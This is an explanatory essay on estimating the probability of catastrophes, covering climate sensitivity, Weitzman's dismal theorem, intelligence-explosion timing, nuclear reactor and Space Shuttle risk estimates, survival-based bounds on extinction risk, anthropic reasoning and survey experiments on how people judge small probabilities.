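In 2020 a team led by Steven Sherwood did this on a larger scale, using the physics of individual feedbacks, the historical record and ancient climates. It found that values below 2°C were hard to reconcile with any of the three, and that ice-age cooling was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. Members of the team wrote on the website Skeptical Science that the sensitivity was likely between 2.6°C and 4.1°C, with a 6% to 18% chance of more than 4.5°C, a threefold range that still matters to anyone planning for the worst case.

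The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity. Its likely range was 2.5°C to 4°C, as quoted by the blogger justdean in *Climate sensitivity*, and its very likely range was 2°C to 5°C, according to Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*. A University of Washington team led by Vince Cooper later re-examined the last ice age. ScienceBlog's *New Study Reduces Absolute Worst-Case Warming Scenario* reports that the worst case became less likely, while most estimates of future warming stayed the same.

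Research published in 2026 differs on the middle of the range. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (2026) estimates the transient response, which is the warming around the time carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year. Even after the record heat of 2023 and 2024, the estimate is about 1.8°C, while some models give more than 2.4°C. Robson's *#ECS in the real world* reports that Castle and colleagues estimated a long-run sensitivity of 2.6°C from records for 1860 to 2023.

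By contrast, a preprint by Gyuleva, Fischer, Knutti and Sippel suggests that earlier estimates of climate sensitivity were too low. Connor (2026), in *Just when you thought it couldn't get worse*, explains that they think natural variability has hidden some of the surface warming. They also find that trends in the Earth's heat balance fit the more sensitive models better. If they are right, modern temperature records are weaker evidence against high sensitivity than they seemed, but the ice-age evidence would still count against the extreme tail.

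### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a fat tail could outweigh every other consideration in climate policy, however small its probability. His "dismal theorem" comes from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008), published in a journal in 2009. A simplified version of the theorem has three steps.

To forecast how much people will be able to consume, let *y* be the natural logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to its expected level. Then *y* is 0 if consumption is as expected and negative if it is lower. Suppose *y* follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is unknown. Weitzman uses uncertainty about a scale parameter like this one to represent uncertainty about quantities such as climate sensitivity.

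The second step is to estimate the standard deviation from past data and average over the values it might have. With ten observations and a standard prior, the forecast becomes Student's *t* distribution, which has fat tails. The chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations below the centre is about one in 3,700, compared with one in 3.5 million if the standard deviation were known.

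The third step is to add risk aversion. An extra dollar is worth more to someone poor than to someone rich, and economists often assume that halving a person's consumption quadruples the value of an extra dollar. That value is then proportional to *e*<sup>−2*y*</sup>. If the standard deviation of *y* is known to be *s*, the average value is *e*<sup>2*s*²</sup>, which is finite. With the fat-tailed forecast, the probability of very negative values of *y* falls roughly as 1/|*y*|<sup>11</sup>, while the value of a dollar grows exponentially with |*y*|. The value eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite.

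More observations would raise the power above 11, but an exponential outgrows any power, so no finite amount of data removes the infinity. Taken literally, the result implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to guarantee one extra dollar in the future. Weitzman drew the less extreme conclusion that fat tails can easily matter more than discounting (giving future costs less weight), which had dominated the economics of climate change.

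### Where the theorem fails

The infinite expected loss comes from futures that make little sense. In the simplified version, the exponential term starts to dominate only when consumption is below about 0.4% of its expected level, and people would have starved long before that. Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on risk aversion. If the tail is thin enough, or if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some point as consumption falls, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

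The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense to place an unlimited value on an extra dollar. He showed that if the value has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on climate policy than a fat-tailed one, because it can put more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Knowing that a tail is fat is therefore not enough to decide how much to spend.

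In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), on julesandjames, Annan says that combining his own fat-tailed prior with Weitzman's assumptions makes the expected loss infinite even if carbon dioxide rises by one part per million, almost regardless of what anyone observes. A method that gives an infinite loss for both a tiny emission and a huge one can't help anybody choose between them. A critique from the Independent Institute, a think tank, adds that Weitzman assumes governments will do nothing to control emissions, which is a fair objection because people could respond as warming becomes apparent. The critique also says that studies of climate impacts do not support catastrophe this century, though that doesn't rule out one later.

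Weitzman answered Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). In a later article on the subject, Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. According to an abstract of the article, he thinks other mathematical forms would lead to similar conclusions, and he finds it disturbing that standard cost-benefit analysis seems unaffected by extreme possibilities.

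With a ceiling, the expected loss is no longer infinite, as Nordhaus and Pindyck argue, but Weitzman is right that the answer can still depend mostly on how bad the worst case is. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to some minimum, and otherwise it stays at today's level. With the same risk aversion as before, an extra dollar in the future is worth 1.1 times as much as one today if the minimum is 10% of today's consumption, 11 times as much if it is 1%, and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.1%. The probability of disaster is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the assumed minimum, which no measurement of climate sensitivity could settle.

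### An infinite wait for an intelligence explosion

Dividing by an uncertain number can also make a danger look far off. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the faster research produces better AI systems. In the model, capability reaches infinity in a finite time if a growth exponent is positive, and never does if the exponent is zero or negative.

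In the version without randomness, if the starting growth rate is fixed, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the exponent. At Li and colleagues' illustrative value of 0.39, the wait is about 17 months. At a tenth of that value it is about 14 years, and at a hundredth, about 139 years. They prove that if the exponent has a positive probability density arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than a time *t* falls only as 1/*t*. The expected wait is then infinite, even if the exponent is certain to be positive.

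Li and colleagues say their numbers are not forecasts of AI development. But if the exponent were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.78, the expected wait for an explosion would be infinite, yet there would be a 50% chance of one within 17 months. Someone deciding whether to prepare should look at the chance of an explosion within a given period, because the expected wait would not reveal this near-term risk.

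## Historical records: past risk estimates and survival so far

Engineers who calculate the risk of an accident that has never happened can test their estimate only by waiting, whereas climate scientists can test an estimate of climate sensitivity against the last ice age. Some of the engineers' calculations are now decades old, so we can compare them with what happened next.

### The Reactor Safety Study

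In a core melt, a nuclear reactor's fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. By the mid-1970s, no commercial American reactor of the usual water-cooled type had had a core melt, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to calculate the risk by analyzing the reactor's parts. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, took three years and cost about $4 million.

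Its main tool was the fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to everything that could cause it. Suppose a cooling system has one power supply and two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The system fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails. If each pump fails independently one time in 100, and the power fails one time in 10,000, the system fails about one time in 5,000. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a mishap such as a burst pipe and trace what could follow.

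The resulting estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The study gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, the central estimate meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study also estimated that an accident killing at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor killing that many by striking an American population centre.

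The NRC then asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which biased the estimate upward, but it also handled failures with a common cause badly, which probably biased it downward.

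The choice of average could greatly change an estimate, as it did when the study calculated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail to work. If the rods failed independently, the chance was one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affected all three, it was one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these figures, one in a billion. Their arithmetic mean is one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and considered the one-in-a-trillion figure too absurd to use even as a bound.

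The study's use of medians worried them less, since anyone who knows the distribution can convert a median to a mean. But the conversion depends on the error bounds they distrusted. Suppose the risk has a log-normal distribution with a median of one in 20,000, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are a factor of five below and above the median. The mean is then one in 12,000. If the factor should have been 20, the same median gives a mean of one in 3,800.

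The nuclear industry instead thought the study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but said the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. The NRC withdrew its support for the overall figure. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the NRC as saying that it did not regard the estimate as reliable.

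In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident saved the study from irrelevance. The study had identified small leaks, interruptions to normal running and human error as important sources of risk, and all three contributed to the accident. It had therefore described how a reactor might fail better than the doubts about its total risk estimate suggested.

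Whether the total was right depends on which accidents count. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents in 18,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one in about 6,200. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000. The count of five treats the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 as separate accidents, although one tsunami disabled them all. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but many happened in the industry's early years or at experimental reactors.

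All these rates are three to ten times the study's estimate of one in 20,000. If that estimate had applied worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents in 18,500 reactor-years would have been about 7%. But the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, which have had one core melt in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At one in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 20%. The American record is therefore mild evidence that the estimate was too low, and the world record is stronger evidence that it should not be applied to reactors with other designs and locations.

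Later calculations may have done better. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses to estimate how often reactor cores are damaged. This method adds up the probabilities that each incident would have led to core damage, then divides by the number of reactor-years. If 1,000 reactor-years produce 100 incidents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of damaging the core, the estimated rate is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. For second-generation Western reactors, they found large improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate similar to the calculated ones. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a fully independent check, because the probability that an incident would have got worse comes partly from the same kind of model.

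*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* reports that safety analyses did much worse on expensive accidents, underestimating the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by about a factor of 100. An analysis can therefore be roughly right about how often a core is damaged and still greatly underestimate the risk of the worst consequences.

### The Space Shuttle

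NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman learned of the managers' estimate while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. He points out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at that rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

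The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*. Two ended in disaster when Challenger broke up during launch and Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights was 39% under the engineers' estimate of the risk and about one in a million under the managers'.

The managers had plenty of data on which to base their figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought great care might bring the rate below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to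 be.

In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes a study NASA needed because a Shuttle was going to carry plutonium. The study found that booster rockets had failed about one time in 40, but NASA decided to assume a failure rate of one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. The US Air Force objected that NASA had no quantitative justification for this.

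Jones traces NASA's dislike of such calculations to an estimate that was far too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, an analysis put the chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the number would do irreparable harm, and stopped the work. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon then succeeded, and the other got home alive. If each attempt had only a 5% chance, the probability of six successes in seven would have been one in ten million. The estimate may have been less wrong than this suggests, because fear of failure drove engineers to make the spacecraft safer.

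One early estimate of the Shuttle's risk was close to its later record. Just after the Challenger disaster, a study for NASA put the risk at one in 78 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' 1996 article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. That rate implied 1.4 losses over the Shuttle's 110 remaining flights, and there was one. The estimate was made before these flights, but a single loss can't confirm it closely. A risk of one in 30 would have had about a 12% chance of producing no more than one loss, and a risk of one in 1,000 about a 10% chance of producing at least one.

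Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, calculated a mean risk of one in 85 per flight, with a range from one in 123 to one in 59. They note that this agrees with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. This match is even closer, but it is weaker evidence because they made the calculation after both losses, and for a vehicle that NASA had improved in response to them. The six remaining flights could provide little evidence about the estimate, since even at a risk of one in 85 there was a 93% chance that all six would be safe.

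The risk also changed over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that it barely improved over the first 25 flights, then fell by almost a factor of ten, in steps, after the accidents revealed what was wrong. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper's summary of NASA's figures, which put the risk at one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's fatal flight. In hindsight, the early flights were about ten times as dangerous as the worried engineers had thought. The calculated one in 85 is close to the overall one in 65 partly by coincidence, because the second figure averages over vehicles with very different risks.

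### Famous failures and ordinary error bars

People study the Challenger risk calculation because the shuttle blew up, and choosing cases this way can make accurate estimates look too low. Suppose engineers correctly calculate a one in 1,000 risk of failure for each of 1,000 machines. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one machine will fail, and historians who look only at the failures will find that every machine they examine had been rated low risk. A fair test would compare the predicted and actual numbers of failures across a complete list of calculations, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

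Selection doesn't explain the NASA managers' error, though. By their estimate, the chance of any loss in the first 25 flights was one in 4,000, so a loss that early would be surprising unless there were thousands of similar programmes. The rocket record was also available before the launch. The Reactor Safety Study is a better test in one respect, because it was famous before any American reactor of that type had melted.

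A record without failures is also evidence about risk, as the Space Shuttle's main engines show. Feynman collected several estimates of the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. The manufacturer's engineers said one in 10,000, NASA's engineers in Alabama said one in 300, managers said one in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought one or two in 100 reasonable. The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and the main engines caused neither of its two losses. The chance of such a record was 64% if the risk per flight was one in 300, and 7% if it was two in 100. The consultant's upper figure therefore looks too high, though improvements to the engines may have lowered the risk after the estimate was made. The flights were too few to distinguish between the three lowest estimates, even though the highest of these is over 300 times the lowest.

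Physical constants let us check past uncertainty estimates without selecting cases that ended in disaster. Physicists publish a value with an uncertainty, and later measurements show how far off the value was. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. For example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,796 ± 4 km/s in 1929 and 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1941. The true value is 299,792.458 km/s, so the 1929 value was within its stated uncertainty, but the 1941 value was off by about four times its stated uncertainty.

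These physicists were experts measuring something stable, and other people could repeat their work. Nobody can do the same for engineers who estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident, so there is little reason to expect the engineers' error bars to be more reliable than the physicists'. This is a reason to widen the range, but it doesn't show whether to move the central estimate up or down.

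### What a run of safe years shows

When a disaster has never happened, the length of the safe record still limits how likely it can be. Laplace's rule of succession turns that record into a credence. It assumes that the chance of disaster is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before we saw the record.

The rule is easy to derive by picturing points on a line from 0 to 1. Drop one point at random to fix the yearly chance, and call it *p*. Then drop another point for each year, with a disaster in any year whose point lands to the left of *p*. This gives each year a chance *p* of disaster, as required. If *n* years have been safe, all *n* of their points lie to the right of *p*, so *p* is the leftmost point so far. A disaster next year requires the new point to land further left still, which would make it the leftmost of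 *n* + 2 points. A new random point is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance is

1/(*n* + 2)

With *s* disasters in *n* years, the same reasoning gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for a disaster next year. Applied to Space Shuttle flights instead of years, the formula gives a 3.8% risk for Challenger's last flight, which followed 24 safe ones. After all 135 flights and two losses, it gives a 2.2% risk for another flight.

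A second method needs no prior. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so any yearly chance above roughly 3/*n* would have made the record less than 5% likely. For 24 Shuttle flights, the limit is 12% per flight. NASA's own later figures of one in nine and one in ten imply a 7% chance of 24 safe flights, so the early success was lucky, but not astonishingly so.

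The limit describes how probable the record would be at each possible level of risk. Finding the probability that the risk is below 3/*n* also requires a prior, so the limit does not mean that this probability is 95%.

A short record without a catastrophe is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. About 80 years have passed since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war, which gives a 95% upper limit of 3.7% a year. Hellman's estimate for a crisis over Cuba ran from 0.2% to 1% a year. The chance of 80 safe years would be 85% at the bottom of that range and 45% at the top, so the record since 1945 is only weak evidence for choosing between them. Lowering the limit to one in a million a year would take about three million safe years.

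Counting only disasters also throws away information. Challenger broke up because a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed. Hot gas had eroded these seals on earlier flights, but managers treated the safe return of those flights as evidence of safety. On one flight the gas had eroded a third as much rubber as a seal could lose before failing, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had intended no erosion at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the seals. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The record should have included these warnings as well as the 24 safe returns, and the warnings should have raised the estimated risk well above what the count alone suggested.

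### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity has survived natural dangers for much longer. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly chance of natural extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Their method covers asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and natural dangers nobody has thought of, because any of these could have caused extinction during that time.

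They assumed a constant yearly rate and calculated the chance of surviving that long at each possible rate. At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, the chance is 10%, and at one in 14,000 it is one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and likely below one in 87,000. The table shows the same calculation for two longer records: the oldest fossils that some researchers assign to our species, and the whole genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*.

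| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | One in 87,000 | One in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | One in 137,000 | One in 23,000 |
| 2 million years | One in 870,000 | One in 145,000 |

An annual risk of one in 87,000 adds up to 0.11% over a century, and an annual risk of one in 870,000 to 0.011%. These are upper limits, so the real risk could be far smaller.

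The last row needs more assumptions. The genus survived because at least one of its branches did, but several of its species died out, so its survival is weaker evidence about the danger to any single species. But humans now live on every continent and in far greater numbers than their ancestors did, which should make most natural disasters easier to survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with how long mammal species and other human species usually last, and with the frequency of mass extinctions. All were consistent with a low natural risk. These comparisons matter because we can observe other species' extinctions without having gone extinct ourselves.

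### Disasters that leave no observers

Humanity's long record of survival may be no evidence that the risk of extinction was low, because however dangerous the past was, anyone studying it must descend from people who survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this objection in *Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that tend to destroy observers.

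Suppose a type of eruption had a 50% chance of happening at some point in our past, and our ancestors would have had a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, five have an eruption with survivors, and 45 have nobody left. Among the 55 histories with people in them, five, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record. Survivors who took that 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. They would underestimate deadlier events even more, and would never find a record of an event that nobody could survive.

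In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the idea that this biases our estimates. The disagreement is over whether we should count our survival as evidence. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that the chance of the eruption was 50% and that it was 5%, and then finds no trace of an eruption. If they take their own survival for granted, finding no trace was 91% likely on the first hypothesis and 99% likely on the second, so their credence in the first falls only from 50% to 48%. But survival was also less likely on the first hypothesis (55% against 95.5%), and counting both facts lowers their credence in it to 34%.

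They would get the same answer by ignoring the issue. The chance of no eruption was 50% on one hypothesis and 95% on the other, and updating on those figures gives 34%. If survival is evidence, the ordinary method already gives the right answer, and correcting it for the shadow would introduce an error.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story makes it plausible that survival counts as evidence about risk. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Survival since 1945 is similar, because people alive then could ask how likely they were to survive the coming decades, and many of them did survive.

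Some philosophers doubt that this applies to the distant past, before there were any observers. In a large enough universe, somebody will survive on some planet even if nearly every planet is deadly, so we should expect survivors somewhere whether most planets are safe or deadly. The answer then depends on whether our evidence is that *someone* survived or that *we* did. This question has no agreed answer and is closely related to the dispute over whether our existence is evidence that life is common.

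We can only observe a past in which humans survived, which could bias estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found it unlikely to affect their upper limits on the risk. Suppose the yearly risk were one in 10,000, and people had been capable of thinking about it since our species was 50,000 years old. We would then expect only about three in ten million of the years with such people in them to come after our species reached 200,000 years. Finding ourselves alive so late would be very surprising, even given that we exist. The bias could hide a risk this high only if observers capable of thinking about it were almost impossible until very recently.

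In *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied the same kind of reasoning to cosmic events that would leave no survivors, such as a collapse of empty space into a more stable state. The Earth's age alone can't show that such events are rare, because observers can only exist where none has happened yet (the shadow argument). But the date when the Earth formed is informative, because if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached their region of space.

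Suppose such a disaster strikes any given region about once every 100 million years, and observers take equally long to evolve on every planet. A planet that formed two billion years before the Earth would be nearly 500 million times as likely as the Earth to last until it had observers. At a rate of once in a billion years, it would be only about seven times as likely. The Earth formed fairly late compared with other rocky planets, so the high rate is hard to believe. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that these disasters happen less than once in a billion years. The result relies on estimates of when habitable planets formed, but not on treating the Earth's survival as a fair sample. They also based their limit for colliders on it.

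Independent records can reveal some of what the anthropic shadow hides. Asteroids leave craters on the Moon whether or not anyone survives on Earth, and astronomers can count the asteroids still in orbit. Researchers can use this evidence to measure any bias in Earth's own record.

### Dangers our ancestors never faced

Past survival puts a limit on a risk only if conditions have stayed much the same. Humans have survived 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and natural diseases. These dangers have changed little, so that record is good evidence about them. It is not evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed for only the last 80 or so of those years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits do not guarantee safety from threats such as nuclear or biological warfare.

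Some old dangers have changed, so the historical record is only partly relevant to them. People survived natural diseases when they lived in small, scattered groups, but a new disease can now cross the world by plane within days. Modern medicine, on the other hand, reduces the danger. The record is relevant to the disease itself, but estimating the effects of travel and medicine requires other evidence.

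New technologies also change while their safety record accumulates. NASA planned to run the Shuttle's engines at higher power to carry heavier loads, and Feynman cites material data suggesting that cracks in the turbine blades would then appear in about half the time. Earlier safe flights were a poor guide to flights at higher power. Even if a technology never changed, ten years without a disaster would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%. A technology with a yearly risk of 5% would have a 60% chance of getting through those ten years safely.

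## Experiments on how people judge small and multi-step probabilities

When a danger is too new to have a safety record, most of the numbers in a risk estimate come from somebody's judgement. Experiments show that people often change their answers when researchers reword a question, although these experiments can't show whether a judgement about extinction is right.

### Leaving branches off a fault tree

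The Reactor Safety Study relied on fault trees, which can miss a danger if nobody thinks to include it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what such a tree leaves out. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and said how many belonged under each branch.

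Other mechanics saw the same tree with three branches missing. The cases from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that much. The error was much larger among people who weren't mechanics. Suppose the three branches would have received 40 cases and "all other problems" 8. The last category should now get 48 cases, but someone who makes half the adjustment gives it 28 and assigns the other 20 to the remaining branches.

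*Fault Trees* also reports that adding detail to a tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made the problem seem more important.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* later tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches. They might not think of causes the tree omits, might be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or might trust the designer to have included everything important. Failing to think of the causes was the most general problem, and vague categories made it worse. Trust in the designer explained none of the neglect. Warning people that a list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much unless they also try to think of what is missing.

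These experiments compared the groups' answers with one another rather than with repair records, so they don't show which tree gave the more accurate answers. But both groups of mechanics were judging the same kind of breakdown, so their differing estimates can't both have been right. Someone who estimates the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, AI and "anything else" will probably give the last category too low a probability.

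### Splitting one possibility into several

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some level of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is then

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

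Splitting a description into parts, called unpacking, usually raises its support. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as a list of traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and all other accidents, but the list tends to seem more likely. Suppose accidents have a support of 1 and all other causes of death have a support of 3. The judged probability of an accident is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If unpacking accidents raises their support to 1.5, the probability rises to 33%. If unpacking the other causes instead raises their support to 4.5, the probability of an accident falls to 18%.

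The experiments confirmed that unpacking an event into specific possibilities raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. Tversky and Koehler also found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but that the total exceeds 100% when people separately judge three or more possibilities. For example, suppose three equally likely outcomes each have a support of 1, but "one of the other two" has a support of only 1.5 instead of 2. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/2.5, or 40%, for a total of 120%. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, such as the number of cases in a group, rather than probabilities.

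Fox and Clemen (2005) found that when people assign probabilities to a list of options, their answers are biased towards giving each option the same probability. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities, as the principle of indifference prescribes, and then don't adjust enough. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it.

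The drift could easily affect estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose someone's considered view is that AI accounts for 10% of all extinction risk, but their answers move only four-fifths of the way from an equal split among the options to that view. They will say 18% if the options are "AI" and "something else", but 10% if AI is one of ten options.

Listing the routes to an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if each route comes with a small probability. In the original research on this effect, people who learned the probability of every route judged the outcome less likely than people who didn't. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reports six preregistered experiments on the effect and a reanalysis of the original research. The reanalysis found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. Those people may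 have misunderstood the numbers. If ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster have a 2% chance each, the total is 20%, but a reader who mistakes the chance of a typical route for the total will say 2%.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

People misjudge small frequencies even when official statistics record them. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. The participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Telling people about the bias and asking them to avoid it did not help.

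The bias applies to causes that are known to be rare. Nobody knows whether extinction is one of them, so we can't infer from the bias that people overestimate extinction risk too.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates of extinction risk depended enormously on how it asked the question. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute first asked 912 American college graduates for percentages. It then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known odds. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. People then filled in *X*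 in "a 1-in-*X* chance" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median answer in percent | Median answer as "1 in *X*", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI.

The institute changed two things at once, so the survey doesn't show how much of the fall came from the "1 in *X*" format and how much from the examples. A better test would use four groups, with two answering in percent and two in odds, and would show the rare examples to one group of each kind. People mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where the numbers are between 5% and 95%, and long odds in contexts such as lotteries, so either format could affect what size of answer they think is normal.

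In a follow-up survey, the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they mean "less likely than anything on your list", their answers depend on which examples the researchers included.

The lower answers aren't obviously better than the higher ones. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a chance of dying out of about 1 in 13,000 over the 78 years from the survey to 2100. At 1 in 15 million, humanity would be over 1,000 times safer than a typical mammal species. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than other mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons, so an estimate that low would need a good argument, and so would an estimate of 5%.

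People don't give stable answers in percentages either. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an American online survey of 395 people, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. For extinction from AI by 2100, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among Americans, although the most common answer was only about 1%. The median in the institute's survey was 2%.

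### Whether experts are less affected

The institute had asked similar questions in a 2022 tournament for domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%, so the public's 5% fell between them. Members of the public who started with similar numbers then lowered them a lot, which Karger thinks should give people pause. As of September 2024, the institute had not yet repeated the survey with experts or superforecasters.

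There are reasons to expect a smaller effect among the experts and superforecasters, since many of the experts already had settled views about these risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the public sample's accuracy on short-range questions was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, roughly the gap between the 3rd percentile and the 50th. But even a much smaller effect could be large. If rewording the question lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude instead of six, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

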